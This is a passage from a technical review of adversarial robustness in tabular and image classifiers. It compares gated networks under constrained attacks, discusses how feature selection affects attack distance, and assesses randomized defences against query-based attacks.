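|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | STG | 72.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 |
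| URL | TabTransformer | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| LCLD | STG | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| WIDS | STG | 65.1 | 68.8 | 63.8 |
| WIDS | TabTransformer | 48.0 | 59.2 | 45.9 |

On URL, the search lowered the gated network's accuracy by 14 points more than the gradient attack did. With TabTransformer, the gradient attack did better than the search on the same data and constraints. This is a warning sign that following the gated network's gradients misses many of its adversarial examples on URL.

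Constraints probably don't explain the gated network's result. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, also ran an attack that ignores the constraints, and counted any output that broke one as a failed attack. On URL, TabTransformer scored 82.5% under this attack and 8.9% under the attack that took the constraints into account. The gated network's score hardly changed, from 59.6% to 58.0%, so the adversarial examples that work on it seem to satisfy the constraints even when the attack ignores them.

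The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the gradient attack, which takes ten steps from each of two starting points while the search tries thousands of candidates. But when Simonetto and colleagues raised the number of CAPGD steps inside CAA from 5 to 100, the gated network's accuracy on URL stayed at 58.0%, while VIME's fell from 52.3% to 46.3%.

Networks without gates can also appear more robust under CAPGD, a gradient attack, than under MOEVA. On LCLD, TabTransformer's accuracy was 27.1% under CAPGD and 10.7% under MOEVA. On CTU, CAPGD never fooled any of the five networks, although MOEVA reduced TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to zero. Accuracy under a gradient attack on CTU therefore doesn't measure robustness, whether or not a network has gates.

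On LCLD, each of the two attacks lowers the gated network's accuracy by about 11 points, and together they lower it by about 13, so they mostly fool the model on the same loans. BF*, an older search that divides numerical features into bins, lowered accuracy to 53.0% on its own, slightly below the result for CAA. In the other 19 combinations of model and dataset, CAA was the strongest attack or tied for it. Three methods that work so differently would be unlikely to stop at nearly the same accuracy if bad gradients were the only obstacle.

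### Longer searches

A longer search lowered the URL score below 58.0%. The table shows the gated network's accuracy under CAA as the number of MOEVA generations grows.

| Generations | URL | LCLD | WIDS | CTU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64.5 | 53.7 | 63.9 | 95.3 |
| 100 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 63.8 | 95.3 |
| 200 | 48.2 | 53.5 | 63.2 | 95.3 |
| 1,000 | 43.7 | 53.6 | 61.6 | 95.3 |

At least 14% of the phishing addresses therefore had valid adversarial examples that the standard attack missed. The gated network still did best after 1,000 generations, at 43.7%, with VIME next at 28.5%. The 43.7% is a better estimate of the gated network's robustness than the headline figure, but it is still an upper bound. It fell by 4.5 points between 200 and 1,000 generations, so a longer search might lower it further.

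The LCLD score did not change, as an evaluator would hope to see from a robust model. Running this search for longer is therefore pointless, though a different attack might still lower the score. WIDS is in between, with a slow decline. More gradient steps also helped the attack a little on WIDS, lowering the gated network's score from 67.1% with 5 steps to 61.8% with 100.

### Larger budgets

Simonetto and colleagues also varied the budget. The scores below are again for the gated network under CAA, with the standard number of steps and generations.

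| L2 budget | URL | LCLD | WIDS | CTU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81.4 | 59.5 | 70.3 | 95.3 |
| 0.5 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 63.8 | 95.3 |
| 1 | 16.1 | 38.5 | 50.2 | 95.3 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 48.9 | 7.8 | 95.3 |

On URL, robust accuracy falls to zero when the attacker can make large enough changes, as it should. The gated network loses its advantage well before that, scoring 16.1% to VIME's 15.9% at a budget of 1, twice the standard. The gates may have moved the decision boundary a little further from the typical phishing address, but not far enough to make a difference at that budget.

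In the LCLD column, robust accuracy rises from 38.5% to 48.9% as the budget grows from 1 to 5. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so the score at 5 must be at least 10 points too high. TabTransformer's score shows the same error, rising from 2.2% to 7.1%. A likely reason is that CAPGD's first step is twice the budget, so at a budget of 5 it may move the input far into regions where the constraints fail, and a search of fixed length then has much more space to cover.

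This does not prove that the attack also fails at 0.5, where the gradient and search methods agree. But the case for the gated network is strongest on LCLD, and nobody has shown that its accuracy there falls to the expected level with an unlimited budget. That level may be above zero, since the attacker can't change the 19 features that the lender controls. Starting each attack from the best perturbation found at the previous budget would remove the contradiction and might also lower the other scores.

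CTU is harder to interpret because no setting changed the gated network's score. TabTransformer, which matched it at the standard budget, fell to 86.5% at a budget of 5. The attacker can change 432 of the 756 features. If those features all run from 0 to 1, a budget of about 21 would be effectively unlimited, so a budget of 5 is far from a full test. The network may rely on features the attacker can't change, or the attack may be unable to handle the dataset's 360 constraints.

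*TabularBench* includes a fifth dataset, on malware, with 24,222 features. The gated network stayed at 93% under CAA, but none of the other four networks lost more than 2 points, so this result is little evidence about the effect of gates.

### Examples built on other models

Transfer attacks don't use the gated network's gradients. Djilani and colleagues saved the adversarial examples from their attack on each model and tested the other models on them. The table gives the gated network's accuracy on these examples.

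| Source of the examples | URL | LCLD | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.3 | 66.0 | 77.6 |
| XGBoost | 89.3 | 63.8 | 76.8 |
| RLN | 84.3 | 63.7 | 70.1 |
| TabTransformer | 86.5 | 59.8 | 72.6 |
| VIME | 81.3 | 62.1 | 72.4 |
| The gated network itself | 56.9 | 52.6 | 63.6 |

Direct attacks do more damage than transfer attacks on all three datasets, so there is no sign here that the direct attacks were too weak. The same study does show that sign for random forests on LCLD. They kept 27.5% accuracy under a direct attack but only 6.5% on examples built for VIME, so the direct attack had missed most of their weaknesses.

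On LCLD, loans altered to fool VIME reduced RLN's score to 7.6%, TabNet's to 9.3% and TabTransformer's to 14.1%, but left the gated network's at 62.1%. These results also count against the explanation that the gated network scores well only because its gradients are misleading. If it used the same features as the other networks in much the same way, examples that fool them should fool it too. Its predictions must depend on the inputs differently, perhaps because closed gates have removed some of the features that the attack changed.

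Even so, this transfer test is fairly weak. MOEVA favors small changes, so many of its examples probably lie just past the source model's decision boundary, where they are less likely to fool another model. When CAA fails on an input, it returns the input unchanged. Examples built on the gated network therefore rarely fool other models, partly because most of them are unchanged inputs. A stronger test would keep increasing the source model's error after the first success and use a source trained to imitate the gated network.

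### How attacking one class can mislead

All these scores are for a single class, so they ignore false alarms. A model that flags more inputs as bad catches more bad cases before any attack, and the attacker has to change those cases more to get them accepted.

The *TabularBench* leaderboard shows that a model can get high robust accuracy by flagging too much traffic. In a June 2024 screenshot of its CTU results for gated networks, the top entry has 98.3% robust accuracy but only 1.3% precision, so about 1 in 79 of the connections it flags comes from a botnet. It flags about 57% of all legitimate traffic, which would make it useless in practice. The ordinary gated network has 98.2% precision but ranks lower because its robust accuracy is 95.3%. A version of VIME flags everything, which gives it 100% robust accuracy and 0.7% ordinary accuracy.

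False alarms do not explain the gated network's lead in the main comparison, though. On LCLD, it catches 66.0% of bad loans in the full test set with a precision of 31.7%, while the other four models catch 66.8% to 69.9% with a precision of 31.4% to 32.6%. On WIDS, its precision is almost identical to TabNet's, yet TabNet's robust accuracy is 5.3%. The gated network raises noticeably more false alarms only on URL, where it marks about 9% of legitimate addresses as phishing, compared with roughly 5% to 7% for the others. That may account for a small part of its lead there.

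The bias matters much more when comparing gated networks that Simonetto and colleagues trained in different ways. Some had adversarial training, and some also learned from synthetic loans generated by CTGAN and TVAE. The last column below is calculated from the accuracy and recall they report for each network on LCLD.

| Training | Bad loans caught | Caught under attack | Good loans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
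| Standard | 66.4% | 53.6% | 36% |
| Adversarial | 15.6% | 12.1% | 6% |
| Standard, with CTGAN loans | 83.3% | 59.5% | 58% |
| Adversarial, with CTGAN loans | 82.0% | 81.2% | 58% |
| Adversarial, with TVAE loans | 68.9% | 67.8% | 39% |

After adversarial training, the gated network approved nearly every loan, so it caught few bad ones even without an attack. The attack removed only 3.5 points, which means the drop from 53.6% to 12.1% in the third column does not show that adversarial training destroyed the network's robustness.

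The results are very different when comparing rows with similar false alarm rates. With CTGAN loans, both networks flag 58% of good loans, and adversarial training raises the share of bad loans caught under attack from 59.5% to 81.2%. The TVAE version flags only slightly more good loans than the standard network and loses about 1 point under attack, compared with 13 for the standard network. Gates alone therefore leave the model vulnerable on LCLD, but adversarial training with suitable data can largely remove this weakness.

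On the URL dataset, adversarial training raised the gated network's robust accuracy from 58.0% to 90.0%, but it also raised the share of legitimate addresses flagged from about 9% to 22%. Some of the gain probably comes simply from flagging more addresses. Evaluators can avoid this problem by adjusting each model's decision threshold so that all the models flag the same share of legitimate cases before attacking the models.

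### Conflicting figures

Someone comparing these papers will find two large disagreements about gated networks, and the detailed results resolve both of them.

The first concerns WIDS. The main results in *TabularBench* give the gated network a robust accuracy of 50.3%, but the detailed results in the same paper and the earlier paper on CAA both give 63.8%, and Djilani and colleagues measured 63.6%. The correct figure is almost certainly 63.8%. VIME's score on WIDS is 50.3%, so someone probably copied it into the wrong column.

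The second concerns adversarial training on LCLD. *TabularBench* gives the adversarially trained gated network 12.1%, but the first version of the paper by Djilani and colleagues gives 81.5%. That version reports the most successful defence for each model, and its figures for the gated network closely match the row with CTGAN loans in the table above. On WIDS, both papers give 85.3% without an attack and about 74% with one. The revised version reports adversarial training without synthetic data and gives 13.4% on LCLD. The 12.1% and 81.5% therefore seem to come from networks that were trained differently.

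The revision also changed some scores for models without gates. TabPFNv2's accuracy on URL under CAPGD fell from 91.2% in the first version to 47.6% in the second, while its accuracy without an attack stayed at 97.1%. The first score had therefore badly overstated the model's robustness.

The revised paper also adds HELOC, a dataset on which a gated network fails. It contains homeowners' credit histories, and the task is to predict whether they will make their payments on time. After adversarial training, the gated network's accuracy on the attacked class was 88.8% without an attack, 15.5% under CAPGD and 15.1% under CAA. RLN, which has no gates, kept 24.5%. The gated network did badly even though the metric favoured it, since the version without adversarial training had correctly identified only 43.4% of the same class. A good score on one credit dataset therefore does not guarantee robustness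 on another.

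## Whether using fewer features makes a model harder to attack

Fixed gates could make a network robust without any randomness, because an attacker gains nothing by changing a feature behind a closed gate. But if a network closes 50 of its 60 gates, an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can still use all of it on the other ten features. Whether the network becomes harder to attack therefore depends on how heavily it relies on those ten.

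### Distance to a linear boundary

A linear classifier shows both possible outcomes. It computes a score $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$ from weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and the sign of the score decides the class. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, give the nearest point on its boundary:

$$x' = x - g(x)\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2^2}$$

The L2 distance to that point is $|g(x)| / \|w\|_2$, the margin divided by the norm of the weights.

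Suppose one useful feature has a weight of 1, and 75 noise features each have a weight of 0.2 because the model has fitted chance patterns in the training data. The norm of the weights is √(1² + 75 × 0.2²) = 2. Dropping the noise features reduces it to 1. The noise features add nothing to the score on average, so the typical margin stays the same and the distance to the decision boundary doubles.

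Now suppose that 16 features are copies of one signal and the model averages them, giving each a weight of 1/16. The norm is √(16 × (1/16)²) = 1/4. A model that keeps only one copy, with a weight of 1, gives the same score to every ordinary input, but its norm is 1, so the distance falls to a quarter. The attacker also has to move only one feature instead of 16.

Stochastic gates encourage both changes. The penalty grows with each open gate, and closing the gates of 15 redundant copies doesn't reduce accuracy. Yamada and colleagues' proof that the best gates match the right features doesn't cover copies, because it assumes that each selected feature carries information the others lack.

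The net effect also depends on how well the ungated model was trained. For example, a model might use all 16 copies and all 75 noise features, with a typical margin of 1. If its noise weights are 0.2, selecting a single copy raises the distance from 0.57 to 1. If better regularisation had already reduced them to 0.05, the same selection would lower the distance from 2 to 1.

### Why the norm matters

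The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so it suits an attacker who is limited by the total amount of change and would rather alter a few features a lot. For a linear model, the L1 distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the largest absolute weight, and the L-infinity distance is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights. The table applies these rules to the first two examples, with a margin of 1.

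| Change to the model | L1 distance | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop 75 noise features | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | 0.06 → 1 |
| Replace 16 copies with one | 16 → 1 | 4 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

Feature selection never hurts in the L-infinity column, but it never helps in the L1 column. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) explains this pattern with a result from robust optimisation. The best penalty against L-infinity attacks is the L1 norm of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. The best penalty against L1 attacks is the largest weight, which spreads the weights evenly and removes no features.

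The experiments used linear support vector machines (SVMs) to detect spam, with 200 words as features, and malicious PDF files, with 114 keywords as features. As the attacker changed more words or keywords, the classifier with even weights lost accuracy most slowly. A classifier trained with a penalty that mixed the two norms had much sparser weights and still kept its accuracy reasonably well.

Evenly distributed weights are not a reliable sign of robustness, though. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers and found almost no correlation between how even the weights were and how many changes an attacker needed. They suggest this is because evenness doesn't take the data into account.

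In linear regression, too, adding features can make a model more or less robust to attack. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, derive conditions under which adding features drives the ordinary test error to zero while the error under attack grows without limit, because the norm of the weights keeps growing. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) gives an example in which extra features make the model more robust, and notes that there are many examples of the opposite.

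For tabular data, a distance can also overstate the work an attacker has to do. If a lender computes all 16 copies from one number on the application form, the attacker changes them all by changing that number. The L2 distance of 4 then counts the same change 16 times, and a model that keeps only one copy is no easier to attack in practice.

### Partly open gates

A gate of 0.3 shrinks its feature to 30% of its value, but the next layer can undo this by multiplying the result by about 3.33. The network then computes the same function as one with a fully open gate, so the feature's gradient returns to its original size and the same perturbations fool the network.

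The gate penalty does not prevent this, because it depends only on the gates and not on the weights behind them. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the penalty is 0.73λ for a gate with a mean of 0.3 and 0.98λ for one with a mean of 1, so it is slightly lower when a small gate is followed by a large weight. Training noise discourages this combination, because a large weight also magnifies the noise in the gate. A separate penalty on the weights would discourage it too. An evaluator should still count a partly open gate as open unless the weights behind it are small.

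### Total change or change per feature

Zhang and colleagues start from several earlier studies in which feature selection made classifiers easier to evade. For example, a spam filter with a smaller dictionary can be just as accurate on ordinary email, but a spammer has to change fewer words to get past it.

Their remedy is to choose features with the attacker in mind. Ordinary selection picks the set of features $\theta$ that maximises an estimate of accuracy, $G(\theta)$. They maximise

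$$G(\theta) + \lambda S(\theta)$$

where $S(\theta)$ is the average size of the smallest change that lets a malicious sample evade detection, and $\lambda$ here sets the weight on security. The method adds or removes one feature at a time, and at each step it retrains the classifier and attacks it.

In the spam tests, a linear SVM used 100 to 400 words chosen from 500. At every size tested, it caught significantly more altered spam with attack-aware selection than with ordinary selection, with no significant loss on unaltered email. On PDF malware, with a nonlinear SVM, attack-aware selection did better in most cases, but few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker knew the classifier fully. These tests compare two ways of choosing the same number of features, so they show that the choice of features matters. The claim that selection itself makes a classifier easier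 to attack rests on the earlier studies.

Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) argue in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* that those studies measured the wrong thing. They trained logistic regression with a LASSO-style penalty on handwritten 7s and 9s, ransomware and malicious PDFs, varying the penalty to get models with different numbers of features. For each model, they searched for the smallest perturbations that changed its predictions. On the digits, going from all 784 pixels to 10 multiplied the attacker's relative effort by 4 under L1, 7 under L2 and 10 under L-infinity.

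These gains are in relative distance, which Bao and colleagues calculate by dividing each distance by $f^{1/p}$, where $f$ is the number of features and $p$ is the norm. For L2, the divisor is 28 for the full model and 3.16 for the small one, so the sevenfold relative gain corresponds to a drop of about a fifth in the L2 distance itself. The L1 distance also fell, to about a third by the paper's account, although its fourfold relative gain would imply a much larger fall. The L-infinity distance needs no correction and rose tenfold. Before division, the results therefore match the linear examples, with selection helping against L-infinity attacks, hurting against L1 attacks and making little difference under L2.

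Bao and colleagues defend the division by arguing that the same total change is easier to notice when it falls on fewer features. They found that the statistical difference between adversarial and genuine samples grew as the number of features fell. But the difference between two sets of genuine samples grew at about the same rate, so the ratio between the two stayed roughly constant. The argument also applies only when a detector looks for such differences. The raw distance is the right measure for a benchmark with a fixed L2 budget, which has no such detector, and for a spammer, who cares how many words to change regardless of the size of the filter's dictionary.

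Selection also reduced accuracy. The 10-pixel digit model was about 4.5% less accurate than the full one. With 10 features, accuracy fell by about 6% on ransomware and only 0.3% on PDF malware.

### Stable features are not always robust features

Gaussian gates choose much the same features on every run, but that consistency is little evidence of robustness to attack. In *Robusta*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) compared stable selection with other selectors and with their own method. Stable selection runs a selector such as the LASSO on many resampled versions of the data and keeps the features that it picks consistently. Their own method uses reinforcement learning to search for features that give good accuracy on both clean and noisy inputs.

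A new two-layer network was trained on each set of features, then attacked with PGD examples built on a second network of the same kind. The table gives accuracy at an attack budget of 8/255 on SpamBase, a set of emails described by 54 word and character frequencies.

| Selection method | Features kept | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable selection | 22 | 91.7% | 18.1% |
| Mutual information | 4 | 85.1% | 14.0% |
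| LASSO | 4 | 80.1% | 55.4% |
| Concrete autoencoder | 4 | 80.4% | 49.7% |
| Robusta | 4 | 77.3% | 68.0% |

Stable selection kept more features than the other methods, so its poor score could come from how many features it kept or from which ones. Mutual information selection, which ranks each feature by how much information it gives about the label, kept only 4 features and did even worse under attack. It scored 41 points below the LASSO, which also kept 4, so the choice of features can matter far more than the number.

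The number of features also seems to matter. When Wang and colleagues added MNIST pixels in the order given by four standard rankings, ordinary accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. However, the SpamBase comparison did not include a network trained on all 54 features, so it does not show whether any of the selections did better than the full set. The attacks were transfer attacks, and a direct attack might have lowered all the scores.

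In a wider comparison, *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested four ways of reducing features on five kinds of classifier, using malware data with more than 260 features, and found none that always helped. Ranking features by mutual information, or by how much accuracy drops when their values are shuffled, usually reduced the damage from attacks. Principal component analysis and recursive elimination often increased it.

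Most of those attacks tampered with the training data. Only one altered just the test inputs, and it added the same number to every feature of every sample, which is a far weaker attack than PGD. The study also scores each method by how much it reduces the drop in accuracy, so a classifier that was less accurate before the attack can look more robust.

### Two methods from 2026

*Adversarial LassoNet* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests kinds of robustness other than resistance to attack, despite its name. The method builds on LassoNet, a network in which a feature can enter the hidden layers only if it also has a nonzero weight in a direct linear link to the output. During training, it perturbs each input in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so that LassoNet's penalty tends to remove features whose usefulness is fragile.

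Huang and colleagues tested their new method on digits whose colour was a misleading clue to the label. When the colours changed at test time, its accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 47.3% for ordinary LassoNet, and the features it chose overlapped more from run to run. On spectra from 87 people screened for lung cancer, the new method scored 76.4% with 256 features, and ordinary LassoNet scored 72.1% with 119. When both kept about 120 features, the new method's score fell to 52.9%. They never attacked the finished networks, so these results don't show whether the networks are robust to adversarial examples.

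Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) did run attacks in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*. Their method, RESSAP, scores each feature by its importance to an existing classifier and by how little that classifier's accuracy changes when small random noise is added to the feature. It then trains ten classifiers on subsets of the top-ranked features, with noise added to the training data, and picks about three of them at random for each prediction.

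| Version | Accuracy, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Single SVM | 94.2% | 100% |
| Full RESSAP | 96.5% | 32.5% |
| Without random choice of classifiers | 96.5% | 35.6% |
| Without added noise in training | 97.2% | 36.8% |
| Without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.5% |

Feature selection accounts for much more of the improvement than randomness. But the only dataset was synthetic, with 600 points and 10 features. Each feature has a different range, and the label depends on the sum of the squared values, so the features with the widest ranges largely determine it. The others are easy to drop without loss, like the 75 noise features above. The data contain no redundant copies of a signal, so they don't cover the case where selection would probably do harm.

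### Which features the attacker can change

If an attacker can change only some features, the L2 distance for a linear model is the margin divided by the norm of the weights on those features. Suppose an applicant's repayment history and stated income carry the same information, and the model gives each a weight of 0.5. The applicant can misstate the income but can't change the history, so with a margin of 1 the distance is 2. Keeping only the income, with a weight of 1, reduces the distance to 1, while keeping only the history makes an attack impossible.

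The gate penalty is the same for both features, so nothing in training favours the safer one. Selection that accounts for attacks can favour it. In the PDF experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker could only add keywords to a file. Their method mostly kept keywords that are more common in malicious files, which the attacker could not remove. A gated network could do something similar if the designer set a higher penalty for features that an attacker can change.

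Closing a gate can also remove a feature that helps reveal an attack. Suppose a fraudster can improve one ratio on an application only by opening several new accounts. If new accounts raise the model's estimate of fraud risk, they partly cancel the gain from the better ratio. If the gate for new accounts is closed, they have no effect on the estimate and the fraudster keeps the full gain.

### Checks for a gated network

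The robust scores of the gated networks on loans and phishing could come from closed gates, but the published comparisons can't show whether they do, because the other networks have quite different designs. An evaluator with access to the trained model can test this better.

The evaluator should first count the open gates, using each gate's fixed value, and repeat the count over several training runs. If nearly all the gates are open, selection can't explain the score. The evaluator should then count how many open gates belong to features that an attacker can change. If a network has 30 open gates and 3 belong to changeable features, the attacker can change only 3 of the features the network uses. The count doesn't measure how strongly the network uses each feature, so it also helps to vary the changeable features over their full allowed ranges and see how often the prediction changes.

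The most informative check is to retrain an ordinary network, without gates, on exactly the features whose gates stayed open. It should have the same layers and training settings as the gated one, and the evaluator should set both to flag the same share of legitimate cases. Comparing a few more networks helps show what causes any difference.

| Ungated network trained on | What a comparison with the gated network tests |
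|---|---|
| The same features | Whether the choice of features is enough |
| The same features, with gate-like noise in training | Whether training noise adds robustness |
| Different features, same number | Whether the number of features is enough |
| All features | Whether selection helps at all |

Suppose the gated network keeps 54% accuracy under attack, an ungated network with the same features keeps 52%, and one with all features keeps 8%. The choice of features then explains almost all of the advantage, and the simpler ungated network would be nearly as robust. If the ungated network with the same features keeps only 10%, the advantage comes from something else, such as the training noise or an attack poorly suited to the gated network.

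For a fair comparison, the attack on the gated network should not change closed features unless a constraint ties them to open ones. Otherwise, a genetic search such as MOEVA wastes candidates and part of its budget on changes that have no effect, which doesn't happen when it attacks the retrained network.

The retrained network is also a good source for a transfer attack, because it uses the same features as the gated network.

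## Random masking against attackers who can only query the model

The best practical argument for random masks applies to attackers who don't have the model's weights and so can't easily average gradients. Someone attacking through a loan application form, for example, has to submit an application for every answer. If masking raises the number of answers needed from 200 to 4,000, the model may be safe in practice even though adversarial examples exist. But masking also gives the attacker a new chance each time they resubmit an application, so its value depends on how people use the system.

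### How query attacks use the answers

Score-based attacks usually track the margin $M(x)$, which is the confidence score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and they succeed when it falls below 0. Some of them estimate a gradient by moving the input a small distance $\mu$ in a random direction $u$ and measuring how the margin changes:

$$g(x) = \frac{M(x + \mu u) - M(x)}{\mu}\,u$$

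NES, an attack from 2018, averages over many directions to get an approximate gradient, then follows it much as PGD would. Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, only checks whether each change lowers the margin.

Decision-based attacks use only the model's predicted label. They choose a direction, use binary search to find the distance at which the label changes, and then look for directions where that distance is shorter. Near the decision boundary, noise can flip the label, and one wrong label can make the binary search discard the half of the range that contains the boundary.

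Both kinds of attack rely on the assumption that the model computes its output from the exact input the attacker submitted. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box*, point out that even a little input noise breaks this assumption. The two margins in the formula above then contain different noise, which can hide a small real change.

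Defenders can add the noise at several points. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) adds Gaussian noise to each query's input. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2024) adds it to the hidden features, usually in the network's second-to-last layer. Other defences change the logits, the raw class scores that a network converts to probabilities.

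### How many more queries noise requires

Qin and colleagues derive a bound on the number of queries that a gradient-estimating attack needs. The bound is proportional to $(\nu/\mu + \sqrt{2}/2)^2$, where $\nu$ is the defender's noise and $\mu$ is the attacker's probe. It is about 6 times as high as it would be without noise when the noise equals the probe, 15 times as high when the noise is twice the probe, and 65 times as high when the noise is five times the probe.

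This is an upper bound, so it shows how many queries are enough for the attack but not how many it needs. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, object that a defender needs a lower bound. The attacker also chooses the probe size, $\mu$. When the noise and the probe were both 0.01, NES failed on almost no images. Larger probes reduce the effect of the noise but measure the gradient less accurately. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, raising the probe size from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

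For searches such as Square Attack, what matters is how often noise makes the attacker keep a bad change or reject a good one. If the margin is roughly linear near the input, the analysis by Nguyen and colleagues implies

$$\Pr(\text{wrong decision}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{r}$$

where $r$ is the variance that the noise adds to the measured difference, divided by the variance of the true differences between candidates. The attacker is wrong 25% of the time when $r = 1$, 40% when $r = 10$ and 47% when $r = 100$. The error rate never exceeds 50%, so noise can make the attacker's decisions close to random but not worse than that. Averaging $n$ queries per candidate divides $r$ by $n$, so with $r = 100$ an attacker who averages 100 queries is back to a 25% error rate.

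### Longer attacks and averaged attacks

Without averaging, Square Attack gains little from more queries against noise. On an ImageNet classifier with feature noise, accuracy was 23.3% after 1,000 queries and 22.2% after 10,000. NES kept improving on the same model, lowering accuracy from 55.1% to 28.4%. A likely reason is that noise inflates some of Square Attack's scores by chance and later candidates can't beat them, while NES averages over many directions, which removes some of the noise.

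Nguyen and colleagues also tested attackers who average ten queries per input. The table gives the accuracy of a VGG19 network on CIFAR-10, where it scored about 95% without an attack.

| Attack | Queries | Averaging | Input noise | Feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1,000 | None | 30.6% | 61.0% |
| Square | 10,000 | None | 27.1% | 58.4% |
| Square | 10,000 | 10 per input | 3.2% | 23.1% |
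| NES | 10,000 | None | 58.0% | 77.9% |
| NES | 10,000 | 10 per input | 78.8% | 86.0% |

Averaging repeated queries makes Square Attack much stronger but NES weaker, because NES gains more from using its queries to try new directions. An evaluator should therefore compare several ways of using the same number of queries. Fu and colleagues tested input noise against four versions of Square Attack, each limited to 2,500 queries, and one ImageNet classifier kept 46% to 57% accuracy. None of the four versions averaged repeated queries, so those scores probably overstate the protection.

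Noise also gave uneven protection against decision-based attacks, which use only the model's predicted labels. A ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 kept over 80% accuracy under the SignFlip attack with either input or feature noise, compared with 20.5% without a defence. But the RayS attack reduced accuracy to 12.0% with input noise and 14.4% with feature noise.

### Random logit scaling

In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) multiply all the logits by one random positive number, drawn anew for each query. This changes the confidence scores but not the order of the classes, so ordinary accuracy stays the same. For example, if a two-class model gives probabilities of 60% and 40%, a factor of 0.5 turns them into 55% and 45%, and a factor of 10 turns them into 98% and 2%. The reported margin between the two classes can therefore change from 0.10 to 0.97 between queries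 on the same input.

The table shows how often Square Attack succeeded against a CIFAR-10 classifier when the attack averaged different numbers of queries per candidate. The attacker had up to 1,000 queries in the first column of results and up to 10,000 in the others.

| Defence | No averaging | 10 queries | 25 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 56.8% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 83.7% |
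| Input noise, 0.02 | 57.0% | 74.2% | 94.9% | 84.9% |
| Output noise | 56.5% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 84.4% |
| Feature noise | 58.9% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 73.2% |

Logit scaling does clearly better when the attacker averages ten queries, but it loses much of its advantage when the attacker averages more. Attacks against added noise succeed less often with 100 queries per candidate than with 25, probably because 10,000 queries then allow only 100 steps.

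In a separate test without averaging, raising the query limit from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the attack's success rate against the narrower scaling range only from 51.3% to 56.4%. Dashtbani and colleagues take such small increases as a sign of "genuine robustness". The table suggests instead that the attacker used the extra queries badly.

The attacker may not need to average. The random factor multiplies every logit, so it cancels if the attacker divides the gap between the top two logits by the gap between the first and third. This ratio reaches 0 when the top two logits are equal. The defended model returns its scaled logits, so the attacker can calculate the ratio without noise from a single query. Dashtbani and colleagues did not try this attack. It would not work on a model with only two classes, such as approve and reject, because there is only one gap.

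Logit scaling never changes the predicted label, so it does nothing against decision-based attacks.

### Gradient confusion

A defence can also mislead score-based attacks without using randomness. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) introduced gradient confusion, which adjusts the returned probabilities so that the gradient an attacker infers from them points away from the true one. The method keeps the predicted label, limits the total change in the probabilities, and increases prediction time by about 15%. With 1,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded on 30.7% of CIFAR-10 images against gradient confusion, 47.3% against logit scaling and 80.5% against input noise.

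Javeri and colleagues then tried two adaptive attacks on an ImageNet classifier. One averaged the results of ten queries for each candidate. The other, Pendulum, reverses its search direction after several steps without progress. Dashtbani and colleagues had designed Pendulum to defeat AAA rather than logit scaling. AAA is an older defence that makes the scores appear to rise when the attack is making progress. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

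| Defence | Averaging | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Logit scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| Gradient confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% |

Javeri and colleagues compare the defences by the stronger attack in each row, which ranks gradient confusion first. But ordinary Square Attack succeeded 33.8% of the time against gradient confusion on the same classifier, more often than either adaptive attack. Gradient confusion always returns the same output for the same input, so averaging ten outputs wastes nine of the ten queries. An attack designed for gradient confusion might do much better, but nobody has tested one.

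### From added noise to random masks

None of these experiments used random masks. They tested added noise, scaled logits or altered probabilities, all on image classifiers. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) found that adding randomness to both the training and the use of random forests made them more robust on intrusion detection and spam data. But an attacker can adapt to a random classifier. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), a simulated attacker submitted each probe several times and discarded those that got inconsistent answers, which raised the attack's success rate by 16.7%.

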